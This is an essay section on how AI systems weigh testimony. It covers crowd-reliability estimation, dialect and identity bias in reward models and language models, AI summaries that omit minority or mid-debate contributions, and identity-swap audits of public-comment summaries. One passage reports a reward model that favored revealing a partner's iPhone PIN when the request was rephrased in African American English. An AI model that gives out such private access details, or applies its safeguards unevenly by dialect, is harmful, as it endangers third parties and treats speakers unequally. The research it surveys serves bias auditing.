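Systems with explicit weights face a practical problem. To measure how often a speaker is right, somebody has to know the right answers, and anyone who knew them would hardly need the speaker. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a solution for medical records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the patient's true response is unknown. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

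1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Score each speaker by how often they gave the provisional answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to speakers with higher scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the scores stop changing.

The full version uses probabilities. If the current estimate is a 90 percent chance that the answer is yes, a speaker who said yes earns 0.9 of a point. The full version can also keep a separate table of errors for each speaker, which distinguishes a person who misses real problems from one who raises false alarms.

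The method can work well. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a version of it to nine small language models, which they describe as witnesses of unknown reliability. They inferred each model's reliability from its answers, without an answer key, and combined the answers using log-odds weights. On a benchmark of 1,560 questions, the combination scored 76.9 percent, two percentage points above the best single model. It did about as well as the same rule with weights fitted to known answers. However, Rozza and colleagues chose models that they expected to fail in different ways, and people in a community may make the same mistakes.

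*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states the key assumption that speakers' responses are independent of one another given the true answer. A prejudice that many speakers share violates this assumption. Suppose seven speakers from one group and three from another answer ten yes-or-no questions. Each group is unanimous, and the groups differ on four of the questions. The seven are always the majority, so if speakers are scored by how often they agree with the majority, the seven score 1.0 and the three score 0.6, even if the three were right every time.

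A score of 1.0 would give an infinite weight, so programs set a limit. With the limit of 0.98 that Rozza and colleagues use, the next round looks like this:

| | Group of seven | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reliability of each member | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Credibility weight of each member | 3.89 | 0.41 |
| Total weight of the group | 27.2 | 1.2 |
| True reliability, if the three are always right | 0.6 | 1.0 |

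Further rounds change nothing. The system now gives odds of about 200 billion to one in favor of the wrong answer to each disputed question. Trying other starting points and keeping the solution that best fits the data wouldn't help the three either. If they are right, seven people made the same four mistakes, and a method that treats mistakes as independent assigns that a far lower probability than three people making them.

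The pattern of answers is the same whichever group is right, so the pattern alone can't show which one is. A system needs other information, such as evidence that the seven share a source or a prejudice. Rozza and colleagues tried an extension in which a wrong answer can act as a "lure" for a whole group of models, but their standard version still assumes independence.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that uses agreement more directly. It assesses annotators, the people who label data for training AI, by combining how often they agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier labels. In the example above, average agreement with the other nine speakers is 0.87 for a member of the seven and 0.69 for a member of the three. Counting self-consistency would give the three some credit for sticking to their answers, but it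 would give the same credit to anyone who is consistently prejudiced.

Simulations show the same effect when groups are not perfectly unanimous. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group. Each of 500 items received five labels, and some annotators labeled at random part of the time. As the two groups' true opinions differed on a larger share of the items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three of its successors kept recovering the majority's opinions but recovered the minority's less and less often.

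The successor method MACE, which estimates each annotator's competence, could have lowered minority members' credibility in the simulation even though its estimates tracked true competence about equally well in both groups. Ivey and colleagues measured this tracking by correlation, which would stay the same if MACE lowered every minority member's score by the same amount. They warn that such methods can lead a researcher to mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for poor ones.

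Their own method estimates a separate true answer for each group. That suits questions such as whether a remark is polite, where each group may have its own legitimate standard. It doesn't help with questions such as whether the water in a well turned brown, which have the same true answer for every group.

Another failure occurs when groups know about different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyzes a case in which one group of workers is expert on some items and ignorant about the rest, and a second group is the reverse. As the number of items grows, errors shrink much faster under plain majority voting than under Dawid and Skene's method. A single score for each person is unsuitable here, since residents may be excellent witnesses to what came out of their taps but poor judges of what the regulations allow, and the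 opposite may be true of the engineer.

Agreement also doesn't protect against a prejudice that every rater shares. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which annotators labeled items connected with a particular group less accurately. Their labels distorted the results of both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. If all ten raters underrate comments from immigrants in the same way, a system that scores raters by how well they agree gives each of them a perfect score.

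The mathematics and the simulations show that agreement-based methods lower the credibility of people who disagree as a bloc. These methods don't use anyone's identity, and they treat a bloc of three people who believe the earth is flat just as they treat three accurate witnesses. The lower credibility is therefore testimonial injustice only when prejudice explains it, for example when the other seven dismiss a type of complaint because of who usually makes it. How often this happens in real data is still a matter of inference.

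### Raters and reward models

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgments. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose summaries that play down certain people's evidence, this training can make the model play down those people's evidence in every summary it later writes.

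Agreement-based scoring is now entering this stage too. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical device rather than the one correct answer. They estimate this preference and the raters' reliability together, using Dawid and Skene's iterative method. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. In one dataset, with 227 annotators and 10,461 comparisons, the average reliability was 0.65. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had rated too few items for stable estimates, so a newcomer can look unreliable even when no one is prejudiced.

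The method improved results on standard tests. In one comparison, a model's win rate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. But the method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12 to 29 percent, and training leaves ties out. So when raters disagree, the minority may lose the vote, or the dispute may disappear from the training data. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguity and noise, and they may often be right. Their main results pool all the raters, so they can't show whether some social groups lost more influence than others.

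Who the raters are can matter as much as the method. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, cites an experiment in which changing the members of a simulated jury altered 14 percent of decisions about whether comments were toxic. It also criticizes treating high agreement as a sign of good data, since the easiest way to raise agreement is to remove the people who disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), another survey, points out that models built around a single hidden truth attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguity in the material.

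Developers who replace human raters with a language model may keep the majority's view without noticing. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. The test is meant to find models that preserve what annotators have in common, and *AltRA-Test* recommends other versions of it for researchers who want to represent each perspective.

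*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several kinds of algorithm designed to represent individual perspectives by predicting how each annotator will rate a text. The predictions were generally better for annotators who tended to agree with others. Annotators who gave more responses did not get significantly better predictions, which suggests that the gap did not arise because dissenters supplied less data. The finding concerns unusual raters, whatever their social group, so this weakness could harm minorities, but the study does not show that it does.

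The best direct evidence about identity at this stage comes from Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 test items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and used rules to translate them into African American English. Then they checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 did worse on the translated items, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

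Some of the errors were serious. One reward model favored a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favored an answer that gave a PIN when the question left out the possessive and the verb "is".

Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored the original standard English answers above their translations, even when the prompt was in African American English. The results for text written by people were less clear. On 2,365 pairs of short texts, nine reward models gave the African American English version significantly higher scores, six gave the standard version higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, unlike the material reward models usually score. The rule-based translations may sound unnatural, which could account for some of the drop in scores.

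It is therefore well established that reward models handle machine-translated African American English worse, but less certain how far this extends to the way people actually write. Mire and colleagues suggest that the shortage of such text in the training data may be part of the cause. They did not test how reward models judge whether a speaker is telling the truth, so the step from a lower score for an answer to a lower credibility weight for a witness is an inference.

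### Dialect, names and language

A system may react to a speaker's identity even if nobody states it. Sociolinguists have long studied this reaction in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge the character of speakers from recordings in different dialects or languages. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in 2024. They gave them tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and recorded which traits the models linked to the writers. The models linked African American English to negative traits such as laziness. As *Dialect vs Demographics* notes, the same models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

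Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have found related patterns. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. It used 2,019 pairs of tweets that express the same intent in the two varieties. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. Even when the models saw each tweet alone, they gave the standard English version better ratings on average. The gap was moderate for being articulate, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and negligible for determination.

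When the models saw both tweets of a pair together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further for two of the three models, contrary to the earlier finding that openly mentioning race produces more careful answers. Side-by-side comparison did not consistently widen the gaps in other versions of Llama. The result still matters for aggregation systems because they routinely compare statements. A test that presents one comment at a time could underestimate the bias of a system that reads hundreds together.

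Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. For tweets rated separately, this narrowed the gap on half the traits but widened it on others, including aggression and rudeness. Fairness training can also create new biases.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) examined judgments related to housing in four language varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias along two dimensions, the racial identity that a variety suggests and its social prestige. A test limited to American dialects would therefore miss some of the people affected.

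*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models continue a text in the dialect it began in. All six models tended to favor standard English continuations, and grammatical features triggered the bias most strongly. In a summary, this preference about wording could damage a writer's evidence, though it need not involve any doubt about her. In African American English, "the water be brown" means that the water is regularly brown. A program that corrects this to "the water is brown" changes a report of a recurring problem into a remark about one moment.

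Ratings of how articulate or intelligent a text seems are related to the competence side of credibility, but they don't measure credibility. A model might rate a resident as inarticulate and still accept that her water turned brown. To show that dialect changes how much credibility the model gives her, a tester would have to present the same factual report in both varieties, set it against a conflicting report and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

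Names and everyday vocabulary can also reveal identity. In Bengali, names and words for relatives often indicate a person's gender and religious background, and the choice between two common words for water can suggest whether a writer comes from India or Bangladesh. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, used such cues to audit software that judges whether a Bengali text is positive or negative. They trained two language models on each of 19 datasets. Of the 38 resulting versions, 61 percent gave significantly more positive scores to text with male identities and 24 percent to text with female identities. On religion, 61 percent favored Muslim identities and 24 percent Hindu ones.

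Das and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the direction of the bias and the backgrounds of the people who built the datasets, most of whom were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. The bias seemed to depend more on the combination of dataset and original model, and the model made specifically for Bengali generally produced less bias than the multilingual one. The audit measured the tone that the software assigned to a text, not belief in its contents. But it does show why testing a system for bias is more reliable than judging it by who built it.

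Speakers of some languages have a more basic difficulty, because models have seen little text in their languages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 languages among their speakers with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little content on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. The paper classes 27 percent of languages as "invisible giants", a generous term for any language above the median in strength and below the median in online presence.

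Khanna and Li argue that the unequal presence of languages online leads to testimonial injustice. They write that a model that processes a statement less well in Swahili than in English in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. Their data establish the unequal presence, but not that models give Swahili speakers less credibility. A model may give a witness too little weight because it misunderstood her Swahili. That is a different fault from underrating people who speak Swahili, and it needs a different repair. A tester could separate the two by having a person carefully translate her statement into English, then giving the model the translation once with a note that she testified in Swahili and once without it. If the note lowers the credibility weight the model gives her, poor comprehension of Swahili cannot be the reason.

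## Whose contributions AI summaries leave out

A language model might drop a contribution from a summary because of who made it, but it can also drop one for reasons unrelated to the author. Several research teams have measured these omissions using real opinions, speeches and public comments. Because they did not change the name or group attached to any contribution, their results show whose views are left out more often but seldom show why.

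### Opinions that few people share

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and human judgments for testing summaries of public discussions. The researchers asked people in the United States ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees and how AI has changed their lives. A different group of 300 people answered each question, producing 3,000 written opinions. Five models then wrote 750 summaries, each covering a batch of these opinions.

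Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

Having people check every summary against every opinion would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's ratings. On judgments held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The best general-purpose model in the same comparison had a correlation of only about 0.20. For representativeness alone, the trained model's correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.20 on two new topics, school phone bans and flexible working. The trained model can therefore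 show average differences across many opinions, but its score for any single opinion is unreliable.

The researchers used the judge to score summaries by 18 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 3.4 to 4 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores improved as the batches grew to about 100 opinions, then leveled off.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country, and counted those who said yes as the minority. All the models' summaries represented minority opinions less well than majority opinions. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, but only about 0.02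 on AI.

People can be wrong about whether others agree with them, so the researchers also used software to find responses with unusual content. One person, for example, argued that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The average gap for unusual responses was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The groups of people identified by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent, but both groups tended to score lower. Across all ten original questions, unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the difference was about 0.001.

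The random comparison shows that neither chance nor the minority's small size explains the gap. It doesn't rule out a flaw in the judge, which may underrate coverage of unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them. The minority study relied on the judge's scores, so human ratings of the same summaries would be a useful check.

These results are not evidence of identity prejudice, because the study defined minorities by opinion rather than social group and gave the models the comments without names. However, people who saw themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, and the researchers suggest that this made their responses easier to overlook. Being repeatedly disbelieved can make people less confident, so earlier injustice could lead them to write hesitantly and then be left out of a summary, even if the model has no prejudice against them.

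### Speaking order, language and party

A comment's place in the list made no consistent difference in DeliberationBank, at least for the two models the researchers checked, but a speech's place in a parliamentary debate can matter a great deal. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested five models on 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. They chose this period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two much smaller ones, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarized every debate twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation.

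Standard measures compare a summary as a whole with its source, so they barely penalize attributing one person's position to another. In a toy debate about office spending, one such measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a separate model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared it with the original speech. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96 percent of their verdicts were favorable.

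This method distinguishes omission from misrepresentation. If much of a speech is missing from the reconstruction, the summary omits that content. When this happens systematically to certain speakers, it is inclusion bias. If the reconstruction contains claims the speech does not support, the summary misrepresents the speaker.

When the models summarized a whole debate in one step, they generally represented speakers in the middle worst. The Claude models favored early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and left out many of those in the middle. The order effect was much weaker in GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect in any of them. Other prompts may work better for other kinds of bias. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) report that framing the task in terms of frequencies made summaries of opinions fairer,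 especially with larger models.

Dividing the work into steps helped more. In the most successful version, the model summarized each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combined the material under each heading and used it to write the final summary. This reduced the order effect in all five models. Combining the speech summaries directly, without first grouping them by heading, did not significantly change the order effect in the Claude models. With the full method, however, the three larger models represented the opening speakers somewhat less faithfully than before.

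The speeches stayed the same and only the method changed, so the improvement suggests that the one-step method caused the problem, not the quality of the speeches in the middle. This result does not contradict DeliberationBank, where a summary could represent a comment well because somebody else had made the same point. A member of the European Parliament, by contrast, was represented only if the summary attributed the point to her.

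Language had a smaller effect. The summaries were less faithful to speeches in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which Cunningham and colleagues used as a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had seen. They expected the official English translations to remove this disadvantage, but it remained. The translations may already have lost some of the content, since the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language. The measurement may also have distorted the result, because the software that compared the reconstructions with the original speeches is weaker in languages with little data, and there were few speeches in those languages. The study therefore can't show how much of the loss came from the summarizing models, let alone whether any of it came from prejudice against the speakers.

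The Claude models also represented speakers from left-of-center parties more fully than other speakers. Phi-4 did the same once the step-by-step method had reduced the order effect that hid this difference. The summaries differed by party mainly in how much of the speeches they left out, not in how often they misrepresented them.

This is the study's closest finding to identity prejudice, because speakers belong to parties. But Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the parties adjusted only for speaking order. The difference may have arisen because left-of-center speakers made more concrete proposals or spoke well-supported languages more often. Even if the models favor left-wing ideas, that would be a bias about content. Establishing prejudice against the speakers would require showing that the same speech fares worse when attributed to another party.

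### Tools for public consultations

Two British government tools sort responses to public consultations in similar stages. Software proposes a list of themes, officials revise it, and a language model marks which themes each response mentions. A contribution can be left out because its theme is not on the list or because the model fails to match the response to the theme.

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that, across 11 questions, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified, or 75 percent. On individual questions the figure ranged from 57 to 85 percent. In live consultations it was 90 percent, but the officials had started from the tool's own list, which may have influenced them.

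The tool also looks for "golden insights", meaning rare themes that may matter for policy. Officials check its list of themes by reading a random sample of responses, which is a weak safeguard for rare views. If one respondent in 500 raises a point, a sample of 200 responses will miss it about two times in three. Human analysts have the same problem, because the department's guidance recommends building a list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. The tool reads every response, so it could find a rare view that the usual procedure would miss.

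The department also tested whether the tool assigned themes less accurately for some groups, using 3,612 answers from people who had reported their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and language. It found no evidence of systematic bias. The few statistically significant differences were under three percentage points and favored Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents over white ones. However, all the respondents came from an online research platform, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The test compared the tool's labels with human ones, so it would not reveal any prejudice they shared. The department did not test the list of themes for demographic bias.

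The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test of the other tool, Consult, on a consultation about disability benefits. The incubator, a British government team that builds AI tools, had 125 people review Consult's work on 87,738 responses. In the main phase, reviewers changed the themes for 27.0 percent of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6 percent of responses from people who did not. They marked responses as fitting none of the themes at almost the same rate for both groups, 4.41 and 4.39 percent. This suggests that the list of themes covered both groups' views about equally well.

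The large sample makes this good evidence against a substantial bias by disability status, though the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own and may have accepted some too readily. They added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so in their judgment Consult's mistakes were mostly omissions. The incubator found that these mistakes had little effect on the ranking of themes, but it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, so the result doesn't apply to rare views. *Consult* (2026), the government's web page for the tool, gives 2027 as the planned date for a full rollout across government.

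In an earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), models such as Llama 2 labelled interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. But the Department for Transport notes that a later version of the study found no consistent pattern across groups, labels and models, so the errors did not consistently disadvantage any one group. The models tested are also now old.

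These tests all check whether software recognizes what a response is about. A correct label does not show that anyone believed the response, and it may leave out the reasons the response gave. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food-assistance program. Four recent models were 91 to 96 percent accurate at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave equivalent answers for only 1.4 percent of the comments. For 78 percent, they gave three or four different answers.

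In one comment, a convenience store worker objected that having to keep a set number of items on display would make fresh food spoil. Gemini labeled the argument "Inventory waste", while Llama labeled it "Small Business Impact". Gemini's label keeps the worker's reason, but Llama's keeps little more than whose interests are at stake. An official who reads only the labels would therefore learn different things from the same comment, depending on which model the agency used.

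Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories from nutrition experts raised full agreement among them to 30 percent of comments, though they still matched human labels only 41 to 70 percent of the time. Some differences between the models disappeared because the list gave them no way to express those differences. Najera and colleagues did not compare social groups, so they can't show whether some people's reasons disappear more often than others'. They argue that comments can have several reasonable interpretations and that officials should see where models disagree.

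### Four explanations for one missing comment

Suppose 900 people comment on a proposed plant, and an AI summary omits one resident's report that her well water turned brown when a similar plant opened. The model may have left out her report because nobody else mentioned wells, because her comment was in the middle of the file, or because she wrote it in a language the model handles badly. Or her name or way of writing may have identified her as a member of a group whose complaints the model has learned to discount.

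Only this last explanation fits Fricker's definition. In the other three cases, the software may have left out her report without judging her credibility.

In principle, a tester can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, such as moving her comment to the top of the file, adding similar reports from other residents, or supplying a careful translation. If her report then appears in the summary, the tester has found at least part of the cause. An identity-swap audit tests for prejudice directly by changing only her name.

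Ordinary differences between groups' comments can look like prejudice unless a test controls for them. Suppose a summary includes 60 percent of the comments in English and 40 percent of those in other languages, regardless of who wrote them. If half of immigrants' comments are in English, compared with 95 percent of everyone else's, the summary will include 50 percent of immigrants' comments and 59 percent of the others. Comparing only comments in the same language removes the gap.

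Adjusting for differences in language can hide prejudice. If a model discounts comments in African American English because it associates the dialect with Black speakers, comparing only comments in that dialect would remove the evidence of this. A comment's language may make it harder for the model to understand and may also reveal who wrote it, and a simple adjustment doesn't separate these two effects.

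Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, distinguish fairness within one summary from fairness across a whole collection. One summary may omit an immigrant's comment by chance. If a hundred summaries each give immigrants slightly too little space, chance is an unlikely explanation even though no single summary looks seriously unbalanced, but the pattern alone wouldn't show what caused it.

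An omission can be unfair even when it involves no prejudice. An agency that owes commenters a fair assessment fails in that duty if its software skips the middle of the file, just as it would if a tired clerk did. The commenters' complaint would be negligence rather than testimonial injustice, and it is stronger once the agency knows about the defect and has a practical way to reduce it.

People can be treated unfairly for how they write before any software is involved. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, argues that institutions develop specialized ways of writing and may disregard people who do not follow them. A resident who describes "how quickly cracks grow in glass" may have the same knowledge as an engineer who writes of a "glass crack growth rate", but the engineer's version sounds more authoritative. A summary that keeps only the technical wording disadvantages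 people who lack a particular education, even if the model has no prejudice against them.

Whether leaving out a rare view is unfair depends on the summary's purpose. A one-page account of public opinion can reasonably omit a view that one person in a thousand holds. But when an agency wants facts rather than votes, as the EPA does, rarity is a poor reason to omit a comment. If only one resident reports brown water, leaving out her comment removes the agency's only evidence of the problem.

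## Auditing by swapping the speaker's identity

An agency could test its software by changing the name on the resident's report about her well and running the software again. Nobody could test Herbert Greenleaf this way, since he heard Marge's suspicion once and only from Marge. This difference matters because Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022) argue, in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter*, that nobody can confidently establish that a particular exchange involved testimonial injustice unless the human hearer openly admits to a prejudice. An accuser would have to show that the hearer has an identity prejudice, that the speaker received a credibility deficit and that the prejudice caused it.

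### Why a single human case is hard to prove

Prejudice is hard to show in people who don't know they have it. Psychologists have tried to detect it indirectly, for example with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good and bad words. But the same person's score can change considerably within weeks, and scores predict behavior poorly. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez cite a 2019 analysis of 492 studies that found no evidence that changing people's scores changes their behavior.

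Even if a hearer is known to be prejudiced, the prejudice may not have affected a particular judgment. Fricker describes a hearer who distrusts a very shy speaker because the speaker's manner looks shifty, and classes this as an innocent mistake. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez add to the example that the hearer is a white man and the speaker a shy African American woman. He might have distrusted anyone who behaved that way, or he might have judged her more harshly than a shy white man. Telling which is true would require the same interview with a different speaker, which never took place.

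Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez also doubt that anyone can identify a deficit, because the evidence doesn't determine how much credibility a speaker deserves. Two unprejudiced hearers can believe the same speaker to different degrees because one is more afraid of being wrong. A speaker's manner doesn't determine how much credibility they deserve either. Liars make more eye contact than people telling the truth. When researchers showed videotaped statements to 509 people, including police, judges and intelligence staff, only members of the Secret Service detected lies better than chance.

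Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez think statistics can reveal testimonial injustice in a population, and they do not conclude that it is rare. They also think repeated judgments can reveal a tendency in one person, such as an employer who keeps scoring women's CVs below equivalent CVs from men. Even then, they point out, the men's scores might be too high, so the pattern shows bias without showing that the women's scores were too low.

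### What a second run can establish

With a model, the causal link is the easiest of the three facts to establish. A tester can keep the statement, change the speaker's name and run the model again with no memory of the first run. If a model always gave the same output to the same input, one pair of runs would show whether the name made a difference to that comment. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez think nobody can find this out for human hearers.

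Real models are less consistent. In a pilot study for the audit of public comments described below, researchers ran each input five times at the setting that minimizes randomness. Depending on the model, between 0 and 44 percent of inputs produced identical text in all five runs. A tester therefore needs to run each version several times to learn how the name changes the range of likely outputs.

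Repeated runs also give evidence of prejudice, in the limited sense that a model can be prejudiced. A model that treats hundreds of statements worse when they are attributed to speakers with a certain kind of name has the sort of general tendency that Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez think evidence can establish in people. Adding a speaker's record of accurate reports would show whether the tendency persists despite evidence that the speaker is reliable.

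Swapping identities does little to show whether a speaker receives less credibility than they deserve. Suppose a system gives more weight to a financial analyst's report about a well than to a street vendor's identical report. If the job has no bearing on the claim, at least one of the two weights is wrong, but the swap doesn't show which. Removing the identity doesn't show it either, because the system may also underrate anonymous writers. To establish a credibility deficit, the tester needs claims whose truth they can check.

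### The steps of an audit

An identity-swap audit usually has six steps:

1. Collect real statements and remove every cue to who wrote them, including signatures, job titles, family roles and place names.
2. Insert new identities in a fixed wording, using several names for each group.
3. Keep one version of each statement with no identity as a baseline.
4. Run every version several times, in random order.
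5. Score the outputs and compare versions of the same statement.
6. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

Removing the old identity cues takes a lot of work. If a comment signed "Michael" still mentions "my husband", the model may be reacting to a gay man or to an apparent mistake. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, planned to check 10 to 15 percent of their automatically edited comments by hand, but the software needed so much correction that they reviewed all of them. Removing cues can also remove evidence. A former plant worker's account of a leak is weaker evidence without the fact that she worked there, so auditors have to exclude some statements from the audit.

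*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models agreed with political statements when the prompt gave no source, attributed them to "a person", or attributed them to a person from China or the United States. The "a person" condition is a useful second baseline. Comparing it with the no-source condition isolates the effect of mentioning an author at all, and comparing it with "a person from China" isolates the effect of nationality.

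Repeating a test with the same input shows how much of a difference is noise. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients from their records, then swapped each patient's gender and first name. Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in 11.7 percent of the pairs. When the record stayed the same, its rating changed 0.4 percent of the time, so randomness explains very little of the result. A tester should also keep a separate count of refusals to assess a report, because dropping them from the average could hide a difference between groups.

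For N statements, the audit estimates the average difference between identity a and identity b:

Δ(a, b) = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b)],

where Yᵢ(a) is the average score over repeated runs of statement i with identity a, and Σ means adding up the differences for all N statements. Because each statement serves as its own comparison, differences in what groups usually write about can't affect the result.

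The meaning of Δ depends on the score. To measure credibility, the tester can give the system two conflicting reports and record the probability it assigns to one of them. Suppose it gives the resident's report a probability of 75 percent when she is a financial analyst and 65 percent when she is a street vendor. The log odds are 1.10 and 0.62, so the change of job lowers her credibility weight by 0.48, in the same units as the weights in the formula for combining reports. Schuster and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tables comes close to this design. Most audits of summaries instead measure things like how much of a comment's content the summary keeps.

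Names also complicate the test because they suggest class, age and religion as well as race and gender, and some recall famous people. To draw conclusions about a group, a tester therefore has to average results over many names. Running the same two names a thousand times gives a very precise estimate for those two names but little evidence about other members of the group.

The final step guards against chance findings. A study that tests four hypotheses on four measures makes 16 comparisons. If the tests are independent and no real effects exist, the chance that at least one result passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 56 percent. A common remedy, the Holm–Bonferroni method, sets a much stricter threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it for each weaker one.

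### Street vendors and financial analysts

Kim and colleagues carried out the most relevant audit for public consultations. They retrieved 9,438 comments on two proposed US rules, one from the Department of the Interior about environmental reviews and one from the EPA about greenhouse gas standards. They removed near-duplicates and sampled 182 comments of different kinds. They then gave each comment 32 identities by combining 16 names with two occupations. The names suggested white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, with two names for each group. Each comment began with a sentence such as "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor" and ended with the same name.

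The other occupation was financial analyst. Kim and colleagues chose jobs that differ widely in prestige and avoided doctors, lawyers and professors, whose titles might suggest relevant expertise. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then summarized every version, using the instruction "Summarize this public comment". They produced more than 106,000 summaries, including those of versions with deliberate spelling and grammar errors.

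Only occupation made a consistent difference:

| Measure | Street vendor minus financial analyst | 95 percent interval | Also found with both alternative prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original comment | −0.010 | −0.011 to −0.009 | Yes |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | +0.028 | 0.015 to 0.041 | No |
| Reading level, in US school grades | −0.71 | −0.80 to −0.61 | Yes |
| Length, as a share of the comment's length | −0.003 | −0.005 to −0.001 | No |

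Kim and colleagues describe these as about 1 percent less similarity, a 3 percent shift toward positive sentiment and a reading level 0.7 grades lower. They consider the difference in length too small to clearly show an effect. The change in tone could matter because 143 of the 182 comments opposed the proposed rule, and a more positive summary may soften an objection. But sentiment was the least consistent measure when they repeated the runs.

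All eight models produced less similar summaries for the street vendor. The gap ranged from about 0.9 percent for Google's models to 1.3 percent for Anthropic's. It also appeared in the comments to both agencies, so a single model or topic is unlikely to explain it.

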